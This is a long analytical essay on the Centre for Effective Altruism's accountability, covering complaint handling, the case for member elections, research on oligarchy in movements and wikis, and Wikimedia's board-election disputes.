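Some readers wanted a second team so that people could report problems to someone outside CEA. Messinger, who then ran the community health team, saw some merit in this but worried that two teams might each miss patterns that one would notice. She was also reluctant to vouch for caseworkers her team couldn't train or observe. The risk of missing patterns is less of a problem than it seems, because the second team could take only the complaints where the first had a conflict of interest, and the two could share names and outlines when the people reporting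 agreed.

After the TIME article, three volunteers outside CEA offered to listen to people who didn't want to talk to the team. Because the movement is small, even alternatives to CEA tended to have ties to it. One of the volunteers worked for 80,000 Hours, which was then also part of EV, and another was paid from a CEA grant.

Outside investigators have been more useful, but their independence depends on who hires them and who decides what to do with their findings. In Fran's first review, an outside lawyer reached the conclusion, but CEA's lawyers conducted the interviews and CEA chose the remedies. She got a written report from an outsider only by appealing. In 2023, CEA's acting head planned an external audit of the community health team's general processes, but he pointed out that it would be external only in a limited sense, because he would be involved and could fire anyone on the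 team.

The team has since written down its rules on conflicts of interest. According to the Centre for Effective Altruism's *What does "community health" mean?* page, caseworkers try to hand a case to a colleague if the accused is a close friend, housemate, past or present partner, or someone who has personally given them money. If the accused is one of EV's leaders, a caseworker's superior or a person who controls a major source of the team's funding, the team instead asks CEA's leadership or its own lawyers about alternatives, such as paying for an outside opinion.

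The first rule would have taken the Cotton-Barratt case away from Wise. The second is much weaker, because a complaint about CEA's leaders could go to those same leaders, or to lawyers who work for them. One reader suggested in 2023 that outsiders should take part whenever someone accuses a very senior leader of serious misconduct. That would work better if the investigator reported to people CEA's chief executive couldn't dismiss. Coefficient Giving is the obvious candidate to fund this, but it would need another arrangement for complaints about its own staff.

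Caseworkers also consult one another more than they used to. In a recent difficult case, Wise wrote, two of them separately reviewed the information and drafted proposals, then compared their drafts. Working separately gives each a chance to catch the other's mistakes, though both have the same employer.

The team that handles complaints is still part of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which lists five members on its website. Four of them take complaints from the community, and one of those four, Catherine Low, also advises EA Funds. In 2023 a reader objected to this overlap. The reader argued that the team hears mostly bad things about people, so an applicant who had unknowingly made someone uncomfortable at a conference might lose a grant over it. Funders need to know about serious misconduct, but an applicant who never hears of a complaint can't answer it. Since EA Funds merged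 into CEA, the same organization has received the complaints, run the conferences and made the grants.

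## To whom a steward answers

The community health team can keep someone out of a conference, but it works for CEA's leaders and can't hold them to account. If CEA itself spends badly, treats people unfairly or picks the wrong strategy, the correction has to come from somewhere else. Several groups could supply it:

| Who | What they can see | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| CEA's board | Accounts, plans and whatever the executives report | Replace the chief executive or change the strategy |
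| Charity regulators | Public filings, and internal records if they open an inquiry | Order changes and, in serious cases, seek to remove trustees |
| Coefficient Giving, the main funder | Budgets, and results on the measures it cares about | Cut funding or attach conditions |
| Staff | Day-to-day decisions | Object, complain formally, leak or resign |
| People who use CEA's services | The services, and what CEA publishes | Criticize CEA on the Forum or stop taking part |
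| Journalists and other outsiders | What CEA publishes and what people tell them | Put off donors and recruits |

The board has the most direct power, but the wider movement has no vote on who joins it, and three outsiders depend heavily on the executives for information. Fran's harassment case got a second investigation because she appealed to the board herself.

Charity law requires trustees to pursue the charity's stated purposes and look after its money. A regulator can step in if they don't, as the Charity Commission did after FTX collapsed, but it won't decide broader questions that most members ask, such as whether growth was a better priority than reform. English law allows a charity to let a wide membership elect its trustees, and many charities do, but CEA would have to choose to adopt this arrangement.

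Coefficient Giving probably has more influence than anyone else outside CEA. In a 2024 strategy post, Robinson wrote that most of CEA's money came from the Open Philanthropy team that worked on global catastrophic risks, mainly those from new technologies. He thought it would probably be wrong to spend that team's money on a conference purely about animal welfare, and CEA also had to show progress on "the metrics our funders care about" to get more funding. One reader compared this to a Center for Medical Studies that got about 80 percent of its money from people interested in cardiology. The reader thought such a center could reasonably hire cardiologists and hold cardiology conferences, but shouldn't claim to speak for medicine. CEA's principles-first strategy is meant to keep it from becoming like that center. If CEA drifted toward its funder's causes anyway, Coefficient Giving would have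 the least reason to object, even though it probably has the most power to stop the drift.

Staff see the most of what a steward does, but the public learns what they know only by chance. In *How effective altruists ignored risk*, Carla Zoe Cremer (2023) describes a draft CEA document that someone leaked to her in 2019. It proposed scoring conference attendees on their "Potential Expected Long-Term Instrumental Value", or PELTIV. The draft would have deducted points for an IQ of 100 and awarded them only for an IQ above 120. It gave low scores to people who worked on poverty or climate change, and the highest scores to those who worked on AI or for EA organizations. The man who came up with the idea told Cremer that it had gone no further and agreed that the community should hear about it. She says nobody told them, so the public learned of it from her essay more than three years later.

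Griffes (2023) shared the essay on the Forum under its original title, and readers disagreed about how bad the database was. One said that charities such as Greenpeace keep similar databases and rate their supporters' likely value. Another doubted that those databases include guesses at IQ.

Users can leave CEA, and many did after FTX collapsed. A reader of Robinson and Howie's strategy pointed out that attendance at CEA's conferences had fallen in 2023 and 2024, and that its newsletter had been losing subscribers since the collapse. These declines don't show why people left, so they couldn't settle whether CEA should respond with growth or, as Neel Nanda wanted, with better governance. The same reader suggested finding out who had unsubscribed and whether they had ever read the newsletter.

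Leaving is also a weak threat when a service is valuable because everyone else uses it. Someone who dislikes EA Global can't get the same thing from a smaller conference, because the people they want to meet are at EA Global.

Outside critics don't depend on CEA. Jacobin complained in November 2026 that effective altruists talk about helping distant strangers while their money increasingly goes to one another. That is a fair challenge to an organization whose main work is building the movement. But a magazine hostile to effective altruism won't help CEA choose between two strategies, and CEA can easily treat its criticism as a communications problem.

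### Team or customers

In the 2024 post, Robinson wrote, "I view the community as CEA's team, not its customers." A year later, he and Howie wrote that CEA exists "to serve the world, not the EA community", though they expected that helping the community would nearly always be the best way to do so. A good reason for this position is that a charity that judged itself by how much people enjoyed its conferences could easily forget the poor people and animals the conferences are ultimately supposed to help.

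Several readers objected to the 2024 version. One thought it gave CEA a way to avoid answering criticism. Most effective altruists contribute nothing to CEA, and its conferences, group support, forum and complaints team look much like services. People judge GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor households, by how well it serves those households, and this reader wanted to judge CEA by how well it equips its users to do good. The reader also said that if the community is a team, CEA should be more open with it, because people can't help much with a plan without knowing the reasons for it.

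Another reader accepted that CEA serves people to improve the world, but pointed out that a business serves people to make a profit and still has customers. This reader suspected that CEA didn't fully want to manage a team or serve customers. Managing the community like a team would encourage groupthink, and many members wouldn't accept it. Treating members as customers would mean trying to please people who are never satisfied. The reader thought CEA should change its name if it wouldn't support the community. A former CEA employee answered that the name refers to effective altruism, not to effective altruists.

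A member of the team that runs LessWrong, who had also run EA Global for roughly its first two years, thought people give CEA the power to solve shared problems because they see it as acting for the community, and on condition that it does. His own team is in a similar position. It has its own aims for LessWrong, but people would rightly be angry if it banned longstanding contributors just because it thought that was best.

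CEA's obligations to its users probably differ by service. One commenter thought CEA had more freedom with EA Global than with complaints or the Forum, since a conference can become central just by being better than the alternatives. In that case CEA's main duty would be to avoid getting in the way, for example by helping attendees meet people who were in town for other groups' events. But a university can usually support only one EA group, so whoever sponsors that group takes an opportunity someone else could have had. The man from LessWrong replied that CEA took over the conference from another organization, Leverage, because both thought the movement should have one central annual event. The commenter accepted that this history could increase CEA's obligations.

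This way of dividing up the question is more useful than the choice between a team and customers. CEA can put the world first and still owe explanations to people who depend on it, especially where its presence discourages anyone from offering a substitute. Answering to the world also puts little pressure on CEA. Almost none of the people and animals it ultimately hopes to help have heard of it, so they can't complain if it does the job badly.

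### The case for elections

Explaining a decision doesn't give anyone the power to change it. *Doing EA Better* (2023), an anonymous post of more than 20,000 words by about ten effective altruists, asked for that power. It called EA "decentralised in theory, centralised in practice" and argued that a few people who answered to nobody made the important decisions in private, and that members could criticize a decision only once it was too late to prevent it. The post drew on research into collective intelligence, or how well groups solve problems, and said this research favors diverse groups whose members can speak as equals.

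The post's main example was MacAskill's attempt to connect Bankman-Fried with Elon Musk about the purchase of Twitter, which might have used up money intended for EA projects. The post asked what a representative sample of members would have decided. But that money belonged to Bankman-Fried, and no change to CEA's constitution would have given members a vote on it.

CEA's growth strategy is a better example of what the post meant. While developing it, CEA interviewed "key stakeholders" and discussed growth at the invitation-only Coordination Forum, where attendees broadly agreed that more growth would be good. Nanda and Leong voiced their doubts publicly only after the finished plan appeared, and Robinson was free to ignore anyone he had met beforehand.

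Cremer, then a doctoral student at Oxford, published her essay the same month. She had interviewed at Alameda in 2018, but had a bad feeling about the company and dropped the idea of working there. She blamed effective altruists for failing to build institutions in which they "could be wrong safely", not for misjudging Bankman-Fried. In February 2022, nine months before FTX failed, she had spent an hour in MacAskill's office arguing for rules on conflicts of interest, incentives for whistleblowers and democratic control of some grants. She says nothing came of it, and that the whistleblower incentives and democratic grant-making would probably have made EA less exposed to FTX.

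Jan Kulveit doubted this in a reply to Griffes, noting that Sequoia, SoftBank and Temasek also missed the problem, despite having billions of dollars at stake and professional investigators. Griffes answered that investors were rushing to close deals, while prominent effective altruists had known Bankman-Fried for years. Griffes has the stronger argument about those leaders, since former Alameda employees had reportedly warned some of them. But this supports Cremer's case for protecting whistleblowers much more than her case for voting. In early 2022 FTX was offering money to a large part of the movement, and I doubt its members would have voted to turn it down.

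Cremer was less sure about elections than about openness. *EA Structural Reforms*, a list she circulated among funders, sorts her ideas by how confident she was in them. She was fairly sure about whistleblower protection, published lists of funding sources and a gradual move to collective grant decisions, starting with experiments on small amounts of money. She was less sure about taking strategy and hiring decisions away from chief executives, and wanted more research on it first. *Doing EA Better* borrowed heavily from the list but went further, proposing that members be able to elect and recall EA's leaders and that EA institutions become democratic within three years.

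The research that both cite is mostly about groups deliberating, often with good information and plenty of time. Thousands of busy people choosing trustees would be in a rather different situation. Cremer's plan to run experiments first and compare the results would help show how much the difference matters.

Michael Plant, a philosopher who directed the Happier Lives Institute, made a more specific proposal in a June 2023 comment on MacAskill's post about decentralization. He wanted CEA to become a society whose fee-paying members elect its trustees or officers, much like the American Philosophical Association. Plant thought people found the Association unobjectionable partly because its members elect its leaders, and because it doesn't control much money or take sides in philosophical debates.

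Plant compared EA to a bicycle wheel. Nearly everyone uses the hub, which includes the main conference, the Forum and the introductory materials, while most other projects are spokes that connect only some people. His rule of thumb was "central role, decentralised control", so members would run the hub and leave the spokes alone. They would have no claim on Open Philanthropy's money. To get the society started, people who had taken the Giving What We Can pledge or attended an EA conference would get their first year free. CEA could then honestly say it spoke for its members.

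He had also applied to join the board of Effective Ventures (EV), saying in his application that he wanted to explore this kind of reform. EV rejected him at the outset without giving reasons. He acknowledged that there may have been many stronger candidates. Still, nobody can introduce elections at CEA without the consent of a board that those elections might replace.

### Who would vote, and for what

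A form and a fee might be enough to define membership. The US Chess Federation accepts almost anyone who pays, and one Forum user pointed out that it doesn't worry about outsiders joining to take it over. People would have more reason to take over CEA because it gives out grants. Forum users have suggested stricter tests, such as attendance at EA Global or a minimum of karma, the points people earn when readers like their posts. But CEA decides who may attend EA Global, so an attendance test would let its leaders choose their own voters, and a karma test would favor people who write a lot. The list of Giving What We Can pledgers is harder to manipulate because an independent charity keeps it, but it leaves out many people who contribute through their careers.

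Low turnout makes any of these electorates easier to capture. Suppose CEA had 10,000 members and 1,000 of them voted. If 100 voters agreed in advance to support the same candidate, and the other 900 preferred the rival by 55 percent to 45, the bloc's candidate would win by 505 votes to 495. The bloc, 1 percent of the membership, would have overturned a clear majority of the other voters. At 50 percent turnout, it would need more than 450 people to do the same.

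Critics also worried that members would vote for what they enjoy, such as more social events, when CEA's work is supposed to benefit poor people, animals and future generations, none of whom could vote. Voters might also know much less about strategy than people who work on it full time. But CEA's current leaders have interests of their own, and elections would give members a way to remove them. Members also wouldn't have to settle the strategy themselves, because the trustees they elect could still hire an expert to do it.

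Delay is a more difficult problem with democracy. The co-director of EA Netherlands, who favored more democracy, admitted that EA's shift from global poverty toward longtermism might have taken much longer under a democratic system, or never happened. Longtermism is the view that improving the distant future is a top moral priority. Whether the delay would have been a disaster or a useful pause depends on whether longtermism is right, which members would have been debating.

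Plant's comparison with a state also has limits. He argued that a body people can't avoid should answer to them, as a government does. One reader replied that most people can't easily leave their country but can easily leave EA. Leaving is easy for someone who reads the Forum now and then, but much harder for someone whose job, grant and friends all come from the movement.

Dependence on donors is the most practical obstacle to an elected CEA. If 10,000 members paid $50 a year, they would raise $500,000, a little over 2 percent of what CEA spent on operations in 2025. To cover the whole amount, each would have to pay about $2,180. An elected CEA would still need Coefficient Giving, which could decide to pay someone else to run the conferences. Plant replied that donors often fund membership societies, and that if one funder can rule out a reform like this, EA must already be very centralized.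 He is right on both counts, but neither point solves the funding problem.

Members could more realistically run the Forum. One commenter noted that others are free to copy its software, servers are fairly cheap, and a small group of volunteers could moderate the site. Members would then control the place where people criticize CEA, even if CEA's funder kept paying for everything else.

Elections might also make CEA more powerful. The Forum user michael pj objected that people confuse "democratic" with "decentralized", and gave the example of open-source software, where thousands of independent projects operate with almost no voting. Another commenter pointed out that representative assemblies historically helped states centralize by making it easier to tax cities. An elected CEA could claim a mandate that no rival had, and people might hesitate to start a competing service if they thought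 members had already decided who should provide it. Plant accepted that election would add to CEA's authority, but thought CEA was already leading in practice and lacked only legitimacy.

Both sides can be right, because elections would spread power more widely within CEA while giving CEA more power over the movement. Plant's plan should appeal to people who mainly fear that CEA will be careless. Those more worried about its dominance should want CEA limited to the few services that only one organization can sensibly provide.

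### Smaller steps

Members could elect some of the trustees. If CEA had five trustees, as Robinson once planned, and members chose two, a bloc that captured both seats would still be in the minority. The two elected trustees would see the same papers as the others and could ask awkward questions before a decision. They would have the same legal duty to the charity as any other trustee, so they couldn't act simply as the voters' delegates.

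One Forum user suggested that national EA associations send delegates to elect CEA's board. Each country would then decide who counts as a member, which is easier than keeping a single worldwide list. But the co-director of EA Netherlands said that most national organizations got nearly all their money from CEA. Their delegates would therefore depend on the organization they were meant to supervise, unless the associations first found another source of funding.

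*Doing EA Better* also recommended citizens' assemblies, in which a random sample of members studies the evidence, discusses it and makes a recommendation. Random selection is a good defense against organized blocs. A faction with 30 percent of the members could win an ordinary election if all of them voted and fewer than 43 percent of the others did. In a random assembly of 50 people, the same faction would have a majority only about once in a thousand draws. The protection weakens if many people decline, because the most enthusiastic members are the most likely to accept. An assembly also needs a membership list to draw from, and somebody has to choose its question and its experts. CEA could try one on a single decision, such as how to weigh growth against other goals, and promise in advance to publish a reply to the recommendation.

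A survey is cheaper but easier to ignore. Cremer's "online forum of concerns" is meant to fix that. Once a year, everyone in EA could raise worries about the central organizations and vote on the most pressing, and an organization would have promised beforehand to address the top few. That promise would make an inconvenient result harder to dismiss, and no organization would have to change its constitution.

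A term limit of, say, six years would bring new people onto the board without an election. MacAskill served on EV's board for eleven years, and after that long anyone might start taking a charity's habits for granted. But the remaining trustees would still choose the new members, and suitable candidates are already scarce.

*Moving Toward More Concrete Proposals for Reform* suggested paying people chosen by ordinary members to work out reforms in detail. If whistleblower protection is a bad idea, for instance, a full proposal should expose its weaknesses. The post warned that reasons against a reform would look like excuses if they were given only after the next scandal. Detail matters because a formal whistleblower scheme that makes sense for CEA's staff of more than 60 would be absurd at a charity with four employees. Wise, Gooen and Donald later compiled a rough list of possible reforms,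 including a project to monitor risks that affect several organizations and sharing more information about organizations with their staff and donors. The list gave reformers better options, but nobody was required to adopt any of them.

CEA has made the most progress on publishing its results. In March 2025 its growth goals were still internal, and a reader asked Robinson and Howie for public targets, an up-to-date dashboard and regular reports on whether the plan was working. Angelina Li, who works on growth at CEA, replied that it had lacked the technical staff to maintain its existing dashboard, and that a dashboard for the whole movement would take a lot of time. In 2026 CEA published its 2025 growth targets alongside the results, so outsiders could compare the two, though they had no part in setting the targets.

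CEA does not appear to have adopted elected trustees, a members' assembly or a binding vote on members' concerns, and its strategy for 2025 and 2026 mentions none of them. In the strategy, CEA promises to continue to "solicit and engage with input and feedback", but this lets CEA decide how much weight to give that input.

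## What the governance of other movements and associations shows

Elections are the usual way to make leaders answer to members, and other voluntary organizations have more than a century of experience with them. Much of the research on that experience starts from the sociologist Robert Michels's *Political Parties* (1911), which argued that even organizations founded to spread power end up with a few people in charge. Michels called this tendency the "iron law of oligarchy". His main example was the German Social Democratic Party, which campaigned for democracy but still came under the control of a small group of officials.

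*Laboratories of Oligarchy* (Shaw and Hill, 2014) distinguishes two parts of Michels's iron law of oligarchy. First, as an organization grows and its work becomes more complex, a small group of professional leaders takes control of how it is run. Second, these leaders develop interests of their own, above all in preserving the organization, and steer it away from what its members want. Michels considered leadership itself "a necessary phenomenon in every form of social life" (quoted in Reagle, *The Iron Law of Oligarchy*).

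"The Tyranny of Structurelessness", an essay from the early 1970s by the political scientist Jo Freeman, makes a related argument about groups that try to have no leaders. Freeman drew on her experience of the women's liberation movement, where many groups had no officers or formal rules. A circle of friends who also talked outside meetings usually made the decisions. The group had never appointed these people, so it couldn't remove them, and newcomers couldn't find out how to join them. Reporters who wanted a spokesperson chose one themselves because the movement hadn't. Freeman recommended that groups vote to give named people specific tasks, make them answer to the group, rotate the jobs and share information widely.

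EA fits her description fairly well. MacAskill could name seventeen senior people whom no member had elected, and Bankman-Fried became the movement's best-known representative without anyone choosing him. But informal influence is weaker than command. Freeman (1979) notes in *Model for Analyzing the Strategic Options of Social Movement Organizations* that most movements are not under hierarchical control, so leaders don't always decide what their movement does.

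Freeman's argument is a reason to make CEA's role formal, so that people can see who holds power and replace them, though Michels would expect the replacements to become entrenched too.

### Whether centralized groups win more

For *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975), the sociologist William Gamson studied what makes protest groups succeed. He took a random sample of 53 groups from the hundreds active in the United States between 1800 and 1945, and recorded whether each group's opponents came to accept it as a legitimate voice and whether the people it represented gained anything new. According to a review by Fuller, 49 percent of the groups won something new for the people they represented.

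*Was It Worth the Effort?* (Giugni, 1998) reports that successful groups tended to be more bureaucratic, more centralized and less divided into factions. Groups also did better if they had a single demand, offered benefits only to people who took part, or used disruptive tactics.

Gamson printed his data in the book, and other researchers reanalyzed it. Steedly and Foley found that the most important factor in a group's success was whether it wanted to displace its opponents or only to win something from them, followed by how many allies it had and whether it was free of factions. Mirowsky and Ross gave most weight to a group's beliefs and goals, then to its organization. Frey and colleagues also found that groups did better if they had no factions and didn't try to displace anyone. Goldstone seriously doubted Gamson's conclusions and thought the wider political situation mattered more. In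 Giugni's account of these studies, factions are a recurring factor, but none of the researchers singled out centralization.

The sample is also small. If about half of Gamson's 53 groups had been centralized, the difference in success rates between centralized and decentralized groups would have had a margin of error of about 27 percentage points. Factional splits are hard to interpret too, because losing may cause a group to split.

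Frances Fox Piven and Richard Cloward rejected Gamson's emphasis on organization, arguing that movements have a chance of success to the extent that they *avoid* building strong organizations. Research on strikes shows that findings about what makes protest succeed in one country may not hold in another. Violent strikes succeeded less often than peaceful ones in Italy between 1878 and 1903, but a study of French strikes found that violence was associated with success. A pattern among American protest groups before 1945 is therefore weak evidence about a network of charities today, most of which aren't trying to force concessions from anyone.

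Gamson also measured centralization inside individual groups. A movement can contain several groups that each have a clear chain of command, with nobody in charge of them all. EA became roughly this kind of movement when the projects left EV. His study gives CEA some reason to be well organized and avoid internal feuds, but little reason to put the Forum, the conferences and the grants under the same management.

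### What makes a local group work

The Sierra Club, which MacAskill considered as a model for a membership system, had 750,000 members in 2003. Members elected its 15-person national board by post. It also had 62 state or regional chapters and 343 local groups, each with its own elected committee. *Leadership, Membership, and Voice* (Andrews, Ganz and colleagues, 2010) compared the local groups to find out why some worked better than others.

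The researchers interviewed 368 chairs of groups and chapters by telephone, and 1,624 committee members, about half of the total, completed a 15-page survey. They judged each group by how far officials, reporters and the public treated it as an authority, how many people took part in its activities, and how much its leaders thought their own skills had improved.

The median group had 1,091 members but only 27 participants, including occasional ones. Four volunteers gave at least five hours a week. Groups with twice as many of these volunteers had about a fifth more participants, after the researchers controlled for membership, money, local politics and activities.

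The researchers also scored each committee's teamwork, meaning how far its members shared goals, planned together and held one another to account. Scores ranged from 2.1 to 4.5, and a group that scored one point higher had about 29 percent more participants and leaders who reported learning more. (The paper's abstract describes effective leaders as working "independently", but its results favor leaders who work as a team.) Teamwork made no clear difference to a group's public standing, which depended more on friendly local politics and the group's own campaigns. Groups that received more money from the wider organization did no better on any of the three measures.

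These are comparisons at a single point in time, so a lively group may attract committed volunteers as well as depend on them. The chairs also estimated their own groups' participation and standing. The main limitation for the dispute about CEA is that the local groups barely differed in how centralized they were, so Andrews and colleagues could not test whether centralization helps, as they acknowledge. The study still suggests that a steward should pay at least as much attention to who runs a local group, and how well they work together, as to the size of its grant.

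The club's national elections are more directly relevant. In the hotly contested 2004 race, about 20 percent of members voted, some 150,000 people, which is enough to make capture difficult. An organized bloc would need more than 13,600 people to reverse a 55 to 45 split among the other voters. In a CEA with 10,000 members and the same turnout, it would need about 180.

Dues supplied 28.6 percent of the club's revenue in 2002, so members can elect an organization's whole board even when most of its money comes from other sources. But dues also give the club's board some income that no single donor can withdraw, and they would give an elected CEA far less of this protection.

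### What happens as wikis grow

Shaw and Hill tested Michels's law on wikis, which are websites that users write and edit together. Wikis seem unlikely to become oligarchies because they can have any number of administrators, who can block users and delete pages, and adding another requires no resources.

They began with 76,473 wikis hosted by a company called Wikia and kept the 1 percent with the most contributors. After they removed those with faulty data, 683 remained. The median wiki had 218 contributors and 7 administrators. The records covered every edit from 2004 to April 2010, so Shaw and Hill could follow each wiki week by week as it grew. Their results imply the following changes when a wiki's number of contributors doubles but its age, its number of administrators and its level of activity stay the same:

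| What they measured each week | Change when contributors double |
|---|---|
| Odds that the wiki adds an administrator | About 14% lower |
| Administrators' edits to pages about running the wiki | About 2% higher |
| Experienced contributors' edits that administrators undo | About 3% higher |

The paper's text describes much larger effects, with rises of 3 and 5 percent for every 1 percent of growth in the number of contributors. But the coefficients in its results table imply rises of that size only when the number of contributors is multiplied by 2.7.

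The first result supports the structural half of Michels's law. Larger wikis were less likely to add administrators. Seattle Wiki, for example, gained contributors steadily until 2010 but added no administrators after late 2005. The evidence that leaders' aims drifted away from those of other members is weaker. On a typical wiki the change was a fraction of an edit per week, and an administrator who undoes an experienced contributor's edit may be right to do so.

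Michels's "law" also has exceptions. Shaw and Hill found some wikis that looked much more democratic than the average. In *Governance, Organization, and Democracy on the Internet* (2009), Konieczny traced the development of an important Wikipedia policy on whether readers can verify what an article says, and found many factors that prevented or slowed oligarchy. In the 1950s, Seymour Martin Lipset and colleagues studied the International Typographical Union, a printers' union whose remarkably democratic institutions they credited to a culture in which members at every level took part. Organizations do tend toward oligarchy, but their habits can hold it back.

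The wikis give Freeman's argument some support, because power became concentrated even where there was little formal bureaucracy. They are not a direct test of it, though, because wiki administrators, unlike the circles of friends she described, have official titles that anyone can look up.

### Wikimedia, where the board can overrule the voters

Wikipedia is part of the Wikimedia movement, which has the same basic division as EA between an organization with money and a community without it. Volunteers write the articles. The Wikimedia Foundation, an American charity, owns the trademarks, raises the money and decides how to spend it. The foundation had $250 million in assets and $180 million in annual revenue, according to *Wikimedia community votes to ratify Movement Charter; Wikimedia Foundation opposes ratification* (Bri, Bluerasberry and Kolbe, 2024).

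The Foundation's board has twelve seats. The board fills five itself, and one belongs to Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's co-founder. The other six go to people chosen through a vote of the volunteers, but *The election that isn't* (Kolbe, Soni and HaeB, 2025) explains that this vote is officially only a recommendation. The bylaws used to provide for community voting. In December 2020 the board replaced this with a vaguer "Community and/or Affiliate nomination process". (Affiliates are recognized groups such as national chapters.) Wales had said the board's biggest problem was a lack of community control, but the final version passed unanimously.

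Voting continued by custom. In 2024, voters ranked twelve candidates in order of preference to fill four seats, according to *One election's end, another election's beginning* (Bri, HaeB and colleagues, 2024).

The same year, Wikimedia voted on a charter that would have moved some of the Foundation's power to a new Global Council. Supporters included the supervisory board of Wikimedia Deutschland, the German chapter, which thought it unfair for twelve people to hold all the power. The Signpost (2024), a newspaper written by Wikipedia volunteers, also set out objections that the Council would control the distribution of funds while deciding its own structure and membership, and that Europeans and North Americans would probably dominate its elections, as they did the board's.

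*Movement Charter/Supplementary Document/Ratification Methodology* counted 117,275 eligible individual voters and required only 2 percent of them to take part. The vote ran from 25 June to 9 July 2024, and 2,451 people voted, 105 more than the minimum. Of those who took a side, 73 percent supported the charter (1,710 to 623), but those supporters were only about 1.5 percent of eligible voters. The minimum also gave opponents an incentive not to vote. If about a sixth of them had stayed away, turnout would have fallen short and the vote would have failed.

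The charter also needed the board's consent, and Wikimedia Canada had pointed out beforehand that a refusal would stop the project even if members and affiliates approved it. On 8 July, with voting still open, the board refused. Its chair explained in *Wikimedia Foundation Board resolution and vote on the proposed Movement Charter* (Tymkiv, 2024) that the internet was changing quickly, the movement's income was growing more slowly than before, and the board preferred practical steps to adopting the whole charter. The board offered three joint experiments, on sharing out money, developing technology and supporting Wikimedia's organizations.

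Victoria Doronina, a board member, was blunter. She called the charter "an attempt at a power grab by the affiliates" and doubted that such a small turnout meant much. Her doubt was reasonable, since affiliates stood to gain from the charter and had good reason to get their people to vote. But the board may itself have led some volunteers to see little point in voting. Four days before voting began, its representatives to the drafting committee published their advice that the board reject the charter. The drafters had asked the board not to reveal its decision until everyone else had voted, and Wikimedia Australia complained that people could reasonably take the advice as an announcement of how the board would vote.

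The board intervened more directly in 2025. Seventeen people applied for two seats, and twelve qualified. Affiliates cut the list to six, and the board then removed two of the six on 3 October, five days before voting began. It had adopted a new policy for reviewing candidates only two days earlier. One of the two, Lane Rasberry, said the board had cited his lack of experience in collective decision-making. A former board member, Samuel Klein, replied that Rasberry had made 60,000 edits over more than 15 years.

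The Wikimedia Foundation's board has a legal duty to the Foundation, so it can't promise to seat whoever wins. Wikimedia Foundation (2025) explained that checking candidates before the vote would avoid a result the board couldn't act on. Checking first is fairer to voters than overruling them afterward. Still, the board could have published its standards before anyone applied, or let the next candidates on the affiliates' list take the empty places, which it ruled out in advance.

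More than 200 people and 20 Wikimedia bodies signed petitions supporting one or both candidates, and many signers promised to boycott the election. Turnout was still roughly in line with earlier years. The election went ahead with the four remaining candidates, two of whom won seats (The Signpost, 2025).

In July 2026 the board proposed permanent rules requiring candidates to have at least two years' recent experience in one of a list of positions, such as a seat on a large organization's board, a senior volunteer role or a place on a Wikimedia committee. Ordinary volunteers could still vote but could not stand, according to *Foundation rejects voluntary recognition of union* (Kolbe, Czarking0 and colleagues, 2026). The board asked for comments and expected to refine the proposal. The rules would probably produce better-prepared trustees, but they also fit Michels's theory uncomfortably well,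 because current office-holders would be limiting candidacy to people who have held office.

If CEA ever adopts elections, it could require members' consent for any change to the voting system. Wikimedia's volunteers lost their guaranteed vote because the board could rewrite the bylaws without their agreement. CEA could also let people outside the board vet the candidates. James Heilman, whom Wikimedia's board removed as a trustee a decade ago, suggested that elected volunteers who had signed confidentiality agreements should oversee who may stand. These volunteers could see candidates' background checks but would have no board seats of their own to protect.

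### EA's own member-run associations

Some national EA organizations already work roughly as Michael Plant wanted CEA to. EA Norway's members elect its board at a general assembly. EA Germany is a registered association. Under German law, the members' assembly of such an association normally appoints the board, changing the association's rules takes three-quarters of the votes cast, and a tenth of the members can demand a meeting. An association's rules can change some of these defaults, but its board normally can't abolish elections by itself, which Wikimedia's board in effect could do.

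The legal form doesn't guarantee much participation. A German association needs only seven members to register, so one with an elected board may represent most of a country's effective altruists or just a few friends. How useful these associations are as a model depends on what share of local effective altruists join, how many vote, and how often seats are contested. If the board regularly proposes one candidate per seat and a handful of people approve the list, the association is closer to the oligarchy Michels described than to what Plant hoped for.

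Members' control is also limited to the association. They can replace a board that organizes poor events, but they have no vote on EA Global, the Forum or CEA's strategy. If the association depends on CEA for funding, a newly elected board may have to persuade CEA before it can change the association's plans.

### How closely these cases resemble EA

The Sierra Club differs most from EA. It has a membership list, income from dues and far more voters than EA could expect, so its experience offers little guidance for a movement where one funder could pay somebody else to do the steward's work.

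Like EA, Wikimedia has a large community whose members never formally joined anything. It can still hold elections because it records who edits its sites, and editing is the movement's main work. EA has no equivalent record, since someone who gives away half their income or works on vaccines may never post on the EA Forum.

The two movements also differ in who has leverage. The Foundation can refuse its volunteers' demands, but it would have little to raise money for if they stopped writing. CEA needs people to attend its conferences and use its Forum, but its largest funder could support most of the movement's charities and research without the conferences or the Forum. Effective altruists who wanted to force a reform on CEA would therefore have less leverage than Wikipedia's editors, who have mostly failed to force reforms on the Foundation.

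EA's national associations are by far the closest match in culture and funding. They have solved the membership problem on a small scale by letting people sign up, though a national association has less power to capture than a body that runs EA Global and makes grants. If several of them published their membership, turnout and contested seats for a few years, the figures would show whether EA's own members vote when they can, which the other cases can't show.

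## Proposals to divide CEA's work among several organizations

Breaking up CEA would limit what its leaders control without requiring elections or a definition of membership. If separate organizations ran the Forum, the conferences and the grants, people unhappy with one could keep using the others. MacAskill raised this possibility in June 2023. He wrote that CEA did many different things, that it wasn't obvious to him why they should all happen in one project, and that EA Funds seemed to have done well since leaving CEA. He left the decision to CEA's next head.

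He had argued the opposite seven years earlier, when he led the merger that gave CEA roughly its present form. Since then, two large services have left CEA's management and one has returned, so the movement has some experience with both arrangements.

### What happened when services merged and separated

Until 2016 CEA was a federation of five largely autonomous teams: 80,000 Hours, Giving What We Can, an outreach team, a policy and research group called the Global Priorities Project, and a central team that handled operations for the rest. MacAskill (2016), in *Some Organisational Changes at the Centre for Effective Altruism*, explained why the founders had kept the teams separate. Each team could try its own approach with its own audience, and donors could choose to fund only one team. The founders also expected 80,000 Hours to be more controversial than Giving What We Can, because it advised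 some people to take highly paid jobs to give more away.

By 2016 outsiders already treated the teams as one organization, and money and staff were easier to find. Two of the teams were each trying to help local groups, which confused staff, donors and members. A committee of the teams' heads made decisions that affected every team, which MacAskill said often felt slow and bureaucratic. He became chief executive of a new CEA that merged four of the teams, while 80,000 Hours kept its own management.

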